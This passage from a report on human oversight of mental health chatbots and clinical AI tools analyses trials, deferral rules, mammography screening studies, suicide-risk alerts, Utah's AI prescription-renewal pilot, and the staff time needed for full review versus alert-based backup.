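The clinicians may also have overseen the app less closely than Olisaeloka and colleagues suggested in their review. Habicht and colleagues write that patients used the app under a trained clinician's supervision, but that software did the constant monitoring. They also write that the company's research team monitored conversations and improved the software.

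The difference between the two Limbic studies' results could come from their designs as easily as from a therapist's involvement, since only one study used random assignment to remove the advantage of motivated users. The participants also differed: the randomized study recruited paid American volunteers who were not in therapy, while the other followed NHS patients whose therapists had chosen their exercises. The two studies together therefore don't establish that the app works only when a therapist is involved.

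### Comparing trials with different human roles

The Therabot trial, in which staff checked every reply, found a clear benefit over a waiting list. Setting that beside the Limbic trial might suggest that supervised chatbots relieve symptoms and unsupervised ones do not. But the measured benefit of any tool depends on what the comparison group received:

measured benefit = improvement with the tool − improvement in the comparison group

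Suppose a chatbot lowers depression scores by six points with or without supervision. One trial compares the supervised version with a waiting list whose members improve by three points, so the chatbot appears to have a three-point benefit. Another trial compares the unsupervised version with a workbook that also lowers scores by six points, so the chatbot appears to have no benefit. The supervised version would look better even though supervision made no difference.

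There is even less evidence on using humans as backup for a generative tool. Neither the Sona study nor Grow Therapy's report on its coach had a comparison group. None of the generative AI studies discussed here randomly assigned patients to different human roles.

A trial that did so could give everyone the same chatbot and the same safety alerts. Half would also get a weekly message from a clinician, while the other half could ask for one. By the formula above, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. The researchers should follow up everyone, including those who stop using the chatbot, and record what patients ask the clinician for.

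### From fixed lessons to conversation

The older trials are a reasonable starting point for such a service, particularly for people with mild symptoms who want to work alone. Patients can still lose interest in a chatbot, and even one that asks about yesterday's exercise lacks what Mohr and colleagues called social presence, which requires another human being. Some users may feel accountable to the chatbot anyway. If many do, a weekly human message will add less than it did to fixed lessons.

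Requests for help may also change when the software is a chatbot. People in the Swedish trial could ask a clinician to explain a confusing exercise, but a chatbot user can ask the chatbot. Human helpers might then hear mostly about problems the chatbot could not handle, or hear nothing because the patient accepted a plausible wrong answer.

The trials used fixed lessons, which, unlike a chatbot, cannot agree with a client that her friend is to blame or invent a new breathing exercise. They therefore could not test whether weekly contact with a chatbot user might help a therapist learn of bad advice that no alert detected. The therapist would have to ask what the chatbot had suggested, and the patient would have to remember it. For a generative tool, equal symptom scores in the two groups would not be enough to choose help on request. The trial would also need to count the harmful replies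 that came to light in each group and check a sample of conversations from both for harmful replies that nobody mentioned.

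## When can a clinical decision tool settle some cases alone and refer the rest?

A chatbot with human backup brings in a person when a conversation looks dangerous. A decision tool can also bring in a person because its own answer is likely to be wrong. In this approach, which engineers call deferral, the software settles the cases it handles well and refers the others to a clinician. For example, a mental health service could use software to book some new patients directly into an online course and refer the rest to a clinician, who decides what they need.

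### The basic rule

A tool should refer a case when:

tool's expected error > clinician's expected error + cost of the clinician's time

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) scores a referral by adding a fixed penalty for consulting the expert to a penalty for the expert's mistakes. The error rates for the tool and the expert must both apply to the kind of case in question, so the tool's average accuracy is not enough to decide whether to refer it.

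The three quantities also need a common unit. Suppose a wrong booking costs the service £1,000 in wasted sessions and later care, and a clinician's review costs £30. The review costs 3% as much as a wrong booking, so it is worth paying for only if the clinician's chance of error is more than three percentage points lower than the tool's. The error rates below are invented.

| 1,000 new patients | Number | Tool wrong | Clinician wrong | Clinician wrong, plus time | Who should decide |
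|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 800 | 2% | 1% | 4% | Tool |
| Mixed symptoms | 150 | 15% | 5% | 8% | Clinician |
| Hard for everyone | 50 | 20% | 25% | 28% | Tool |

If the service follows the rule, it can expect about 34 wrong bookings and 150 reviews, at a total cost of £38,000. If the tool decided every case, the service could expect about 49 wrong bookings, costing £48,500. If clinicians decided every case, they would make 28 wrong bookings, but their 850 additional reviews would bring the total cost to £58,000.

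If a wrong booking might mean overlooking someone at risk of suicide, and the service puts the cost of that mistake at £100,000, the clinician's time adds only 0.03 percentage points to their 1% error rate. The total of 1.03% is below the tool's 2%, so the clear cases should go to a clinician too.

In the last row of the table, the tool keeps the cases on which it does worst because the doctor would do even worse on them. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma. The model may be poor at recognising the kind that lacks pigment, but if the doctor is even worse at it, referring those patients makes their diagnoses less accurate. A simpler tool that refers every case below a fixed level of confidence would make this mistake, because it ignores how well the doctor is likely to do. For the 50 patients in the last row, a service might do better to get more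 information, for instance by phoning them, than to accept either the tool's answer or the doctor's.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train a model to learn prediction and referral together, so that it concentrates on cases where the expert is weaker. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) applied a similar idea to antibiotic prescribing. The software could choose a drug or defer to the doctor, and the researchers could raise the reward for deferring. Once it deferred on more than 40% of cases, its advantage on the remaining cases grew, because it was keeping the cases doctors handled worst.

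### When the estimates are wrong

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Suppose the tool estimates its error rate on patients with mixed symptoms at 5% when the true rate is 15%. Because 5% is below the 8% threshold, the tool settles all 150 of these cases itself. The service then pays £48,500, the same as it would with no referral rule, and nobody notices the problem because the tool has not flagged any of these cases as uncertain.

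In the Boston clinic, AMIE's confidence had no association with the accuracy of its diagnoses. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) had more success with a separate model trained to predict when a classifier of medical texts would be wrong. The classifiers were wrong on 73% of the items this model flagged, compared with 12% and 18% of all items in two tests. But the study referred flagged items to another AI model, so it does not show how clinicians would have handled them. A service also needs to know what share of all errors such a model catches.

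A tool can also make an error because it lacks information. If a patient does not mention that she stopped taking lithium last month, the tool may assign high confidence to a booking that would be sensible for anyone else who gave the same answers.

The clinician's error rate can also change, because it is usually measured in ordinary practice, where easy and hard cases are mixed. Once the tool takes the easy cases, clinicians lose routine practice and reminders of what a typical case looks like. If their error rate on the 150 referred patients rose from 5% to 13%, referral would cost the service £50,000, which is more than it would cost to let the tool decide every case.

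Clinicians might equally improve, because they would have more time for each patient and would know that every case in the queue needed thought. The fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors is a reason to worry about lost practice, but those doctors were not working through a queue of hard cases. A service therefore has to measure its clinicians' accuracy again after it introduces the tool. Clinicians also have to judge some of the cases the tool settles alone, without seeing its answer, or the service will never find out about the tool's confident mistakes.

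### Who still reads the mammogram

Breast screening is a good test of dividing cases between a tool and clinicians, because biopsies and later diagnoses show which readings were correct. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women.

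In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual practice. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers. The score determined whether a second radiologist read a mammogram, but the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

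The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors later diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

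The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. AusDoc's headline is therefore too strong. The trial established that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The higher sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, although it held only for invasive cancers, not for those still confined to where they began. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but the researchers did not formally test this difference.

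Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the arrangement detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Because one radiologist still read every mammogram, the number of readings could hardly have fallen by more than half. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of choosing who gets a second reading from that of AI help during the reading.

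Radiologists did even more of the reading in Germany's PRAIM study, where two of them read every mammogram, including those the software labelled "normal". *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) describes the software's two functions. It labelled mammograms "normal" when it judged them very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a safety net, which displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area if a radiologist was about to clear a mammogram that the software found highly suspicious. The radiologist could then look again or dismiss the warning.

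Among 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without it, and the share of women called back for more tests was no higher with AI. But radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways the analysis could not fully correct. Some of the authors also work for Vara, which makes the software.

The safety net reverses the usual order of deferral, because the human judges first and the software then flags cases for a second look. In a mental health service, a clinician could sort the new patients, and software could flag only the bookings that seem most dangerous, such as an online course for someone whose referral letter mentions a recent overdose.

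Neither study shows how well AI would do if it cleared mammograms without a radiologist. Mental health services also have no equivalent of the biopsy to show whether the tool or the clinician was right. The three psychiatrists who rated AI replies for Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about suicidal thoughts and hallucinations, the cases where a service would most want to know. A service could count patients who later arrived in crisis or had to change treatment, but some of them would have done so even after a sensible first decision.

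### Getting a clinician to act

Referring a case does not help if the clinician ignores the referral. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of telling clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that a patient might be at risk of suicide. The study took place in three groups of neurology clinics, which did not routinely ask every patient about suicide, although some neurological diseases raise the risk.

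When a patient checked in, the team's own statistical model used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic details to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. An estimate of 2% or more triggered an alert, which happened in 596 of 7,732 visits. The computer randomly chose one of two forms for each alert. In the interrupting form, a window opened on the clinician's screen, and she had to respond to it or dismiss it. In the passive form, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel of patient information, and the same window opened only if she moved the cursor over them.

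| | Interrupting alert | Passive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment after that decision | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The model and the clinicians were the same in both groups, so the difference came from the form of the alert. The share of visits in which clinicians decided to assess risk was about 11 times higher. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times higher, but that figure is an odds ratio.

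The passive alert may have been no better than no alert. In the same clinics a year earlier, clinicians recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by similar patients, compared with 4% under the passive alert. The researchers searched the older notes for words found in the newer ones, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A service that adds a risk score to a corner of the screen should not assume that clinicians will use it.

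Interrupting clinicians has limits too. They did not decide to assess risk in 58% of the visits, and when they did decide to, the notes contain no assessment nearly half the time. They may have asked about risk without writing it down, or clicked the button to close the window and then run out of time. The alerts appeared in only 8% of visits. If they had appeared in every visit, clinicians might have started closing them without reading them.

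Walsh and colleagues found no record of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or psychiatric emergencies in either group during the following 30 days. The trial was too small to show whether alerts prevent suicide attempts. However, the model's average risk estimates, about 3.4% with the interrupting alert and 3.3% with the passive one, implied about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Prevention is unlikely to explain the difference, because about ten of those attempts would have been expected in the passive group, where clinicians seldom asked about suicide. Either the records missed some attempts or the model's estimates were far too high for these clinics.

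A model whose estimates are too high can still rank patients correctly, which is enough for choosing whom to ask. The deferral rule needs accurate estimates, because it compares them with the clinician's error and the cost of her time. The trial also reported no outcomes for the 7,136 visits without an alert, so it cannot show how many people at risk the model missed.

### Utah's prescription renewals

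In Utah, the company Doctronic plans to move from having physicians check every decision its AI makes to having them see mainly exceptions. The AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

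A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription database for a newer version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent changes in her health and any blood tests she should have had. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list of 192 medicines included common antidepressants such as sertraline and drugs for blood pressure, asthma and diabetes.

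The software must pass a case to a physician when the answers conflict, the case is complex or the patient may be having complications from the drug. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI. Regular review shrinks in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy.
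2. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

In the second phase, a patient could be taking the medicine before anyone reads her answers. In the third, a person will read most patients' answers only if something triggers an escalation.

The company published results for the first five months in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. The 97% figure favors the software because the second physician could turn a disagreement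 into an agreement, but no second physician reviewed the cases where the first had agreed.

The AI did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Reviewers considered 31% of its clinical escalations overly cautious, and one of the founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save physicians time, but the cases they had already reviewed would be weaker evidence about the new version. Doctronic's physicians made all these judgements, although the state has started an independent review.

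About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the software had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to affect ordinary patients. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited anyone.

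#### The pilot in late 2026

Public accounts suggest physicians were still approving every renewal. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a second-hand Hungarian news report from October, also says that a physician had to approve each recommendation. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post from November, describes the service as still open to patients, which would mean the state had extended the agreement.

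Two accounts of the plan differ from the signed agreement. The agreement sets the first quota at 250 patients, but Nonalgorithmic gives it as 250 requests in each group of medicines, which could help explain why the first phase has lasted so long. The agreement requires a review of all cases in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare describes a check of 10%. The state can amend the terms in writing, so these differences may be later changes or mistakes.

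Nonalgorithmic, citing state data obtained by journalists, reports 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. It is not clear what happened to the others. Some patients may have given up or asked for a medicine that was not on the list. But how much physician time the software saves depends on how many requests it can finish, so the low number matters even if every renewal was correct.

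#### The dispute over oversight

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that nobody had consulted the board, and warned that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

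In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every renewal. This answers the worry about the first phase, but the board also objected to what would come later. The state's better argument is that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals and that the software must ask about side effects and whether the drug still works. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, it is fair to compare the pilot with that hurried practice, but the pilot has no group of patients whose own doctors renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

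HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah kept the programme but removed two drugs from the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the software should have access to patients' health records. Without those records, the software may depend on a patient to remember a test result that would change the decision.

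#### How good is good enough?

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum score, while later Utah agreements do. A fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a pilot with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, so they can disagree on at most four requests in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would not have met either threshold.

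Legion's software also has "hard stops". It must pass the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thinking, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A general agreement rate is a poor measure of how well it does this, because software that missed every hard stop could still score above 98% if fewer than one patient in 50 had one.

Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne creams in Utah, must meet a separate requirement. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions, and it must not miss any hard stops, before review can be reduced. That is a better test, but HealthDay reports that the first phase covers only 100 patients. If five of them had a hard stop and the software caught all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such cases, by the same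 reasoning as for the Boston chats (0.55⁵ is about 5%).

Doctronic's patient numbers are small too. If reviewers found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it could still be about 0.25%. Before allowing less review, a regulator could require a minimum number of dangerous cases as well as a minimum number of patients. If there were too few dangerous cases, it could make up the difference with invented patients whose answers should trigger a hard stop.

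High agreement might also reflect automation bias, so some of the reviewing physicians should decide before they see the AI's recommendation.

### What clinician-facing tools need in writing

A tool that only advises clinicians can start to settle cases without anyone deciding that it should. If nobody looks at the patients it marks as low risk, it is already making those decisions alone. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide based on an article in a psychiatric journal, recommends that services define what a tool is for, have clinicians supervise its recommendations, plan for crises and document how its output influences care. For software that sorts new patients, a service might write:

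| | What the document should settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which patients and decisions the tool may handle, and which it may not | Suggests an online course or an assessment for adults; never discharges anyone or handles a patient with a recent overdose |
| Supervisor | A named person with the time and authority to overrule or switch off the tool | The duty psychologist, with two hours a day set aside |
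| Escalation route | What triggers a referral, who receives it, how soon they must act and who covers for them | Any mention of suicide interrupts the duty psychologist's screen; a second clinician gets it after 15 minutes |
| Record | What the tool recommended, what the clinician decided and why, and what happened to the patient | Software version, the tool's confidence, the decision and its reason, and any crisis within 90 days |

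A clinician named as the supervisor must actually supervise. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a clinician can be the named prescriber for a renewal without ever dealing with the patient, and the state will not discipline the clinician for relying on the AI in that role. HealthDay reports that Nolla's prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them. A patient who sees a doctor's name on the label could reasonably assume the doctor made the decision.

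The escalation route should specify what form the alert takes as well as who receives it, because a message in a side panel at Vanderbilt led to few assessments. The record should show that the clinician responded and what she did, because many of the clicks at Vanderbilt had no matching note.

The guide also recommends training clinicians in how the tool fails and auditing it for accuracy, changes over time and differences between patient groups. If the tool settles some cases alone, the audit has to include patients it did not refer. The document should specify how many of these patients a clinician will assess each month without seeing the tool's answer, and the error rate at which clinicians would take back all such cases. It should also require a new test whenever the company changes the model or the referral threshold.

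## How do the two designs compare on staff time, delay and missed harm?

A service choosing between an integrated and a backup role for clinicians weighs their time against the number of people each design would miss. Nobody has compared the two designs directly, but simple calculations from published figures show which quantities matter most. The figures come from different products and user groups, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not predict what any one service would find.

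### A simple comparison

Suppose users hold *C* conversations a day, and in *N* of them the user is in danger, for instance because of suicidal thoughts. In an integrated role, a reviewer spends *m* minutes on every conversation. She notices a share *k* of the users in danger (her catch rate) and reaches a share *g* of those she notices.

staff hours a day = *C* × *m* ÷ 60

people in danger with no human contact = *N* × (1 − *k* × *g*)

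When staff serve as backup, the software raises *A* alerts a day and staff spend *r* minutes on each. The software detects a share *d* of the people in danger, and staff reach a share *h* of those it detects.

staff hours a day = *A* × *r* ÷ 60

people in danger with no human contact = *N* × (1 − *d* × *h*)

Contact has its own symbol, *g*, in the integrated role because someone who notices a danger may still fail to reach the user. A counsellor who watches live can type into the chat, so *g* may be close to 100%. A clinician who reads the transcript the next morning has to telephone, and may reach users no more often than Sona's counsellors did.

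| | Starting value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *C*, conversations a day | 1,200 | Grow Therapy's 352,649 in about ten months |
| *N*, conversations with a user in danger | 12 | 1%, from the random sample read for Stamatis and colleagues |
| *m*, review minutes per conversation | 5 | Assumption |
| *k*, catch rate | 65% | Assumption, borrowed from the dermatology experiment |
| *g*, contact once noticed | 100% | Assumption: the user is still in the chat |
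| *A*, alerts a day | 22 | The scoring software flagged 11 of the same 600 conversations |
| *r*, minutes per alert | 30 | Assumption, covering repeat calls and notes |
| *d*, detection | 100% | Sona's test result for active suicidal thinking |
| *h*, reach rate | 42% | Sona's second group |

With these values, live review takes 100 staff hours a day and the backup role takes 11. Reviewers reach about eight of the 12 people in danger. Backup staff reach five, so under that design most people in danger have no contact with a human, even with perfect detection.

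The reviewers also spend 30 minutes on each person they notice, which adds about four hours. Live review therefore takes about 93 more hours a day than the backup role and leads to contact with about three more people, or roughly 34 hours for each additional person.

This counts only danger to the user. A reviewer who reads everything can also spot bad advice from the AI, while an alert based on what users write will miss most of it. If 12 conversations a day contained a harmful reply, a reviewer with the same catch rate would find about eight of them.

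### Checking the staffing figures

If each clinician could review for six hours a day, 100 hours of review would take about 17 clinicians on duty, or 23 full-time posts to cover a seven-day week. Five minutes of a clinician's time is enough to read about 1,200 words, or to watch a 15-minute chat while monitoring two others. Some conversations are much longer. Bentley and colleagues capped theirs at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise the time clinicians spent rating them. A 4,000-word conversation takes about 17 minutes to read, so 1,200 such conversations would take more than 330 hours.

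These calculations assume that Grow Therapy would hire reviewers, but every client already has a therapist. Scult and colleagues report that more than half of the company's roughly 25,000 clinicians have at least one client who uses the coach. If 12,500 therapists divided the conversations equally, each would have about 28 to read over ten months, which would take an average of three minutes a week.

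Some therapists would have far more to read than others, and someone would have to pay for their time. They would also be reading the conversations after the client had received the advice. Still, a therapist who reads less than one conversation a week would not lose concentration from monotony.

The backup figure is too low for a different reason. Alerts can come at any hour, so a service that wants a quick response must pay people to wait for them. Keeping one counsellor on duty round the clock takes 24 staff hours a day, even if only 11 of them are spent on alerts. Sona's protocol for acute cases requires a second person to call the emergency contact, which brings the total to 48 hours. At five minutes each, 288 conversations can be read in 24 hours. A service with fewer conversations a day would use less staff time reading them all than keeping one counsellor on call, unless it shared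 that counsellor with other services.

The number of alerts also depends heavily on what triggers them. Sona had 50 conversational alerts among 650 people with symptoms in 30 days. At that rate, 100,000 similar users would generate about 7,700 alerts a month, requiring 3,850 staff hours. Including the questionnaire alerts would raise the monthly totals to about 43,700 alerts and 21,850 hours.

The time needed to read every conversation depends on how many each user has. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion*, a study of a tool from the meditation company Headspace, reports an average of 2.9 sessions per user for the newer version and 6.1 among those who kept using it. If 100,000 users each had 2.9 conversations in a month, reading them all would take about 24,200 hours, slightly more than answering all of Sona's alerts. At 6.1 conversations each, it would take about 50,800 hours.

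Later months should bring fewer alerts, because 133 of Sona's users gave a worrying answer on the opening questionnaire, which a service would not repeat every month. The backup role takes more staff time than full review once alerts per conversation exceed *m* ÷ *r*. If reviewing a conversation takes five minutes and responding to an alert takes 30, the threshold is one alert for every six conversations.

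### What would reverse the ranking

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their starting values. The hours for full review leave out the time spent responding to people in danger.

| | Full review: hours a day | Full review: people contacted, of 12 | Backup: hours a day | Backup: people contacted, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 100 | 7.8 | 11 | 5.0 |
| Reviewers catch only 30% | 100 | 3.6 | 11 | 5.0 |
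| Reviewers read afterwards and reach 42% by phone | 100 | 3.3 | 11 | 5.0 |
| Backup staff reach 70% | 100 | 7.8 | 11 | 8.4 |
| Software detects only 45% | 100 | 7.8 | 11 | 2.3 |
| One conversation in six triggers an alert | 100 | 7.8 | 100 | 5.0 |

Clinicians may be able to make contact in about 70% of cases. *Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials, one with US Navy sailors and one with veterans, in which a licensed clinician called participants who gave worrying answers to regular questionnaires. The clinicians made contact in 69% of cases in the first trial and 71% in the second. These figures count cases, so they are best compared with the 35% of Sona's second-phase alerts that led to contact.

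Repeated attempts accounted for much of the success with the sailors. Clinicians reached 33% on the first attempt, another 20% on the second and 16% on the third. In the veterans' trial, clinicians decided that 75 of the 200 alerts did not need a call, often because the person's risk appeared stable. They reached people after 45% of all alerts, much closer to Sona's result. Participants in both trials had joined a study about suicide prevention, so they may have been more willing to take a call than someone who had downloaded a wellness app.

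Detection could be much worse than the starting value. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI for family caregivers, found that four general-purpose models recognised between 12% and 45% of crisis signals. The best model recognised 58% of direct statements but only 31% of hints, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. These scores are provisional and were assigned by another language model, and a dedicated classifier should do better. *aipsy-judge* reports that its small local model found 92% of crises.

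If detection is already that good, a service should spend its next hour of staff time on reaching people. In this example, raising detection from 92% to 100% would let staff reach 0.4 more people a day, while raising the reach rate from 42% to 70% would let them reach three more.

### Waiting for a person

In a backup design, the user gets the software's reply in seconds but may wait much longer for a person. Sona's counsellors first tried to make contact an average of about 11 minutes after an alert, but that figure gives no information about the people they never reached. The classifier in the study also ran only after the conversation had ended. *Building safety into mental health AI*, a page from Sona's maker, Pelago, describes the screening as happening in real time, which would remove that part of the delay.

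When a counsellor must approve each reply, every user waits, including those in no danger. If one counsellor handles messages that arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others, standard queueing theory gives:

average wait before review = average review time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of her time that she is busy. Suppose a review takes one minute. A message then waits an average of one minute before she opens it if she is busy half the time, and nine minutes if she is busy 90% of the time. Over a conversation with 15 replies, the total wait before review grows from 15 minutes to more than two hours.

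Short waits therefore require staff to be idle some of the time. At one minute per reply, approving 15 replies in each of 1,200 daily conversations would take 300 hours of work a day. If counsellors were busy only half the time, this would require 600 paid hours. A large team sharing one queue could keep waits short with less idle time, but the approvals would still take 300 hours.

### People who would otherwise get no care

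Services often cannot hire all the staff they need, contrary to the assumption made so far in this comparison. Stamatis and colleagues cite estimates that only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment, and that the median wait for psychiatric services in the United States is between 43 and 67 days.

Suppose the service has only 20 clinician hours a day. At five minutes each, clinicians can review 240 conversations, so if they had to review every one, the service would turn the other 960 away. About 2.4 of the 240 users would be in danger, and the reviewers would contact one or two of them. If clinicians worked the same 20 hours as backup, the service could handle all 1,200 conversations and they could contact five people in danger, provided they could cover the hours when alerts arrive. When staff are scarce, continuous review can therefore help fewer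 people in danger than backup does, even though it gives each user better protection.

This is the best argument for a backup role, but it holds only if the chatbot is worth offering. In the trial of Limbic Care used without a therapist, symptoms improved no more than with a digital workbook. A service that could review only 240 conversations could offer the other users a workbook instead, with no risk of a harmful chatbot reply.

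It also depends on who the users are. Some of the people in crisis whom Ajmani and colleagues surveyed turned to AI because they could not get professional help, and for them a chatbot with backup may not replace any other care. Grow Therapy's clients already have therapists, and most of the people Sona's counsellors reached were already in treatment. These groups gain help between appointments, which is worth less than a first chance of care.

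People whom a service turns away may also go to a general-purpose chatbot with weaker safeguards. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that clients locked out of their coach could do this. They say clients generally recognise the value of a supervised tool, but give no data.

### Privacy and strain on staff

With the starting values, staff read 1,200 conversations a day under full review and 22 in the backup role, ten of which are false alarms. Users who know that someone will read everything may say less, which would lower the reviewer's catch rate.

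A service can limit the exposure of clients' conversations by restricting who may read them. At Grow Therapy, only the treating therapist and designated quality reviewers can see a client's conversations. Software such as *aipsy-judge* could also screen transcripts on the service's own computers, so the text does not go to an outside AI company.

The two roles probably tire people in different ways. Reading hundreds of ordinary conversations is monotonous, and some of the other conversations are distressing. Bentley and colleagues gave their raters access to mental health support even though the conversations were simulated. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, counsellors using the Indian hotline's copilot reported less mental strain, but some worried about losing their skills.

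An on-call counsellor faces more emergencies, has interrupted nights and makes many calls that go unanswered. Most people who do answer will not be in immediate danger. In the veterans' trial, clinicians reached people in 89 cases and rated 83 of those cases as low risk. Glasner and colleagues describe Sona's staffing as adequate for the alerts it received, but do not report how the counsellors coped.

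### Must a human always be involved?

Those who want a human involved in every case argue partly from the nature of therapy. In *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare*, Ruan, Hu and colleagues (2026) call a human in the loop a "non-negotiable default". They argue that the bond between patient and therapist is the most reliable predictor of a good outcome, and that software can only imitate the empathy behind it. They add that clinicians can't defend recommendations they don't understand, and that nobody can be held accountable for a harmful recommendation made by software alone.

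These are strong reasons for giving every patient a responsible clinician, but they don't show what that clinician must read. Ruan and colleagues want clinicians to keep authority over all clinical decisions, and want software to pass alerts to a professional. If a tip about caffeine counts as a clinical decision, somebody must approve it, and such approvals would take hundreds of hours a day. If it doesn't, Sona's design meets much of the requirement, although its counsellors never reached 58% of the people who triggered alerts. Ruan and colleagues also warn that checking the AI's output could overload clinicians and distract them from patients.

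In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, six experts addressed whether there must always be a human in the loop. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, said yes, because nobody has shown that AI can judge its own workings without bias. He wants human experts from outside the project to assess the results. An independent trial or audit could meet that demand without a clinician in each conversation, though Kleinman also believes that AI should only support human judgement.

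Nicholas Jacobson, one of the Therabot researchers, supported continuous human oversight for now but would reduce it as evidence of safety grows. He names its cost as the main drawback. The comparison supports his timing. Reading 100 conversations a day takes about eight hours, but a new service usually has few users, so full review takes the least staff time early on, when the developers know least about how their chatbot behaves.

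The legal scholar Hank Greely answered that it depends. He would require a human until developers prove that their tool does at least as well without one, but he does not rule out that human interference could make some tools worse. The formula has no term for harm that reviewers cause, but in the g-AMIE simulation, physicians' edits made the diagnoses worse in more scenarios than they made them better.

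Robert Levenson, a psychologist, objected to judging AI by its worst incidents without asking how often human therapists have similar ones. Therapists also miss suicidal patients, and after training they rarely have anyone checking their work. He suggested that AI might one day review recordings of their sessions, so that patients would want software involved as well as a person. By his standard, the four or seven people a day without human contact should be compared with the number a human therapist would have missed.

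Alison Darcy, who founded the chatbot company Woebot Health, wants companies to publish their crisis protocols and summaries of how their tools perform in use, though she did not say whether a human must always be present. If the summaries included the number of alerts and the detection and reach rates, outsiders could repeat this comparison with one product's own figures.

### The case against reviewing everything

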